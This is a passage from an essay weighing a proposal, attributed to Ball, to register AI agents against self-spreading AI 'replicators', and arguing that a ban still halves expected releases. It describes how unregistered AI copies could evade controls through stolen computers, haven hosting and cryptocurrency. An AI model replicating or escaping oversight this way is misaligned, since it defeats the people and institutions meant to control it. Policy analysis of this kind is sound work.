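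The comparison with drug dealers is uncertain because nobody knows whether AI agents would respond to incentives the same way. A replicator instructed only to spread has no reason to do legal work. But registration has an advantage against havens, because banks and cloud companies in cooperating countries could refuse to serve unregistered agents without anyone's permission, much as they refuse to deal with people under sanctions.

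The identity system Ball describes would also fail in familiar ways. An AI copy on a stolen computer doesn't need a bank account, and a bulletproof host in a haven could rent machines to unregistered agents for cryptocurrency. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system, and he doubts that the American government could do it.

His prediction about the first release may well be right, but it is not a good argument against a ban. Suppose 20 people in the world are able and willing to release a replicator, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one release within five years is almost 100%. If a ban halves each person's annual chance to 5%, the chance of at least one release is still over 99% (1 − 0.95^100). But the expected number of releases falls from ten to five, which leaves half as many outbreaks to contain.
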